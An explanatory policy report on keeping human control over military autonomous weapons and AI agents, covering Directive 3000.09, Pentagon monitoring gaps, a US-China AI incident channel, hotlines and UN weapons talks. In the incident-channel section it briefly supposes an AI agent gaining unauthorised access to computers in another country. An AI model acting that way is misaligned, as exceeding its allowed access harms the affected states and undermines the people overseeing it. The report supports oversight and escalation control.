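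Regular tests can show whether a stop mechanism works. US exchanges require important trading firms to join a test of the market-wide trading halt at least once a year. Armed forces could run similar tests, but the rival would not take part, so the tests would measure only how fast one side can stop its own systems.

Monitoring has to continue after a system enters service, and the Pentagon does not always plan for this. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), though some of the projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines are a memo rather than a binding instruction,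 and the office that teaches staff about them had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts.

### US rules on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, and it allows such weapons under certain conditions.

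Several of those conditions would slow an escalation. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing, so in effect it stops by default. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and use realistic opponents who adapt, although they cannot test against a rival's secret software. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them before they enter service.

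The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle. The exemption covers weapons aimed at objects, but a computer may mistake a crewed jet for a missile. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in urgent cases.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, so it would not restrain an agent that disabled a foreign server. It also applies only to weapon systems, which may leave out targeting software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

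The directive binds the department and its staff, but it is not a law, and the department can rewrite it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the 2023 text still applies in full. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a hurried revision could endanger American and allied troops if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

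Congress could make the central requirement harder to drop. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. But Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July to protest the Iran war, and it then stalled, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Even if the bill passed, the word "appropriate" would leave the department wide discretion.

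### Understandings between the United States and China

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's account at the time was narrower than that of the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which describes an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Under the White House's version, a military could still use AI to detect launches, rank threats and recommend a response, as long as a person made the decision. The statement is a political commitment with no inspections or penalties, and it does not slow a conventional or cyber exchange that might lead leaders to consider nuclear weapons.

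The two governments went further in September 2026, when they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. Their main difference is that the US version uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

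In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development. The White House had promised the next round of talks by November, but it is unclear whether they took place. So far, the agreement commits the two governments to build a channel but does not require either to report any particular event.

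Such a channel would shorten the intervention time by helping people work out sooner who did what. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed days to discover that they were investigating the same attack, and two governments might need longer. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably assign technical staff. He suggested that one trigger could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country.

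Past crises show both the value and the limits of hotlines. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, Washington used its hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. But after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined a call from the US defense secretary. A hotline is also far too slow for an exchange in which each round takes a few seconds. It could help most in the hours afterwards, when leaders decide whether to treat what their machines have done as an act of war.

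Rules agreed before a crisis would not depend on leaders reaching each other during it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would keep their distance, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks on each other. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Such rules would make a rival's machines easier to predict. But compliance would be harder to check than it was with Soviet ships, which sailors could watch, because much of what matters in an autonomous system is in its software.

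### The conventional-weapons talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's five-yearly review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Instead, a group of government experts has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

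Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. This makes agreement harder, but a treaty without the main military powers would do little to stop their machines from reacting to one another.

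The outcome does not require governments to do anything new with their weapons. They remain bound by existing humanitarian law, which, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Obeying this law does not prevent escalation. For example, a drone strike that destroys an unmanned radar in an empty desert may be lawful and still start a war.

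A future international agreement could also help slow escalation. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and restrictions on others. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate would reduce the number of enemy machines it could meet. But an agreement on conventional weapons might not cover software agents that attack networks, and the case for removing human approval is strongest for those agents.

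### Whether restraint gives away speed

Critics of such limits argue that a force that pauses for approval will lose to one that does not. This argument now appears in American doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The guidance describes an expected shift from people starting actions to AI starting them while people watch, and states that fast warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

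Hegseth made a related complaint on 30 September, when he announced a new command for autonomous warfare. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

The usual argument for limiting a fast system is that a force needs reliable limits before it can use its speed. The Patriot missile system's record supports this. After its mistakes in 2003, the crews lost the use of a fast system because nobody could trust it to tell a jet from a missile. Better identification and training would not have slowed the crews down, and might have let them keep using the system.

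The reply works less well for human approval, which does take time. In the earlier air-defence example, the crew had at most 30 seconds to decide, so an approval that took a minute would have come too late. The same minute would hardly matter for a strike on a fixed site that planners had listed months before. Critics of restraint are right about the last seconds of defence, but they often apply the same argument to attacks and retaliation, where a force can usually wait.

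Neither argument addresses how reliability affects the decision to delegate. In the delegation game, fear of their own machines' mistakes can keep both states from delegating. More reliable machines make delegation more attractive to both, but the danger from the interaction between their systems remains, because a weapon that always hits the right target can still take part in a runaway exchange. The most important limits for controlling escalation are therefore those on how strongly, how often and how far a system may respond to a rival, even when it is working perfectly.
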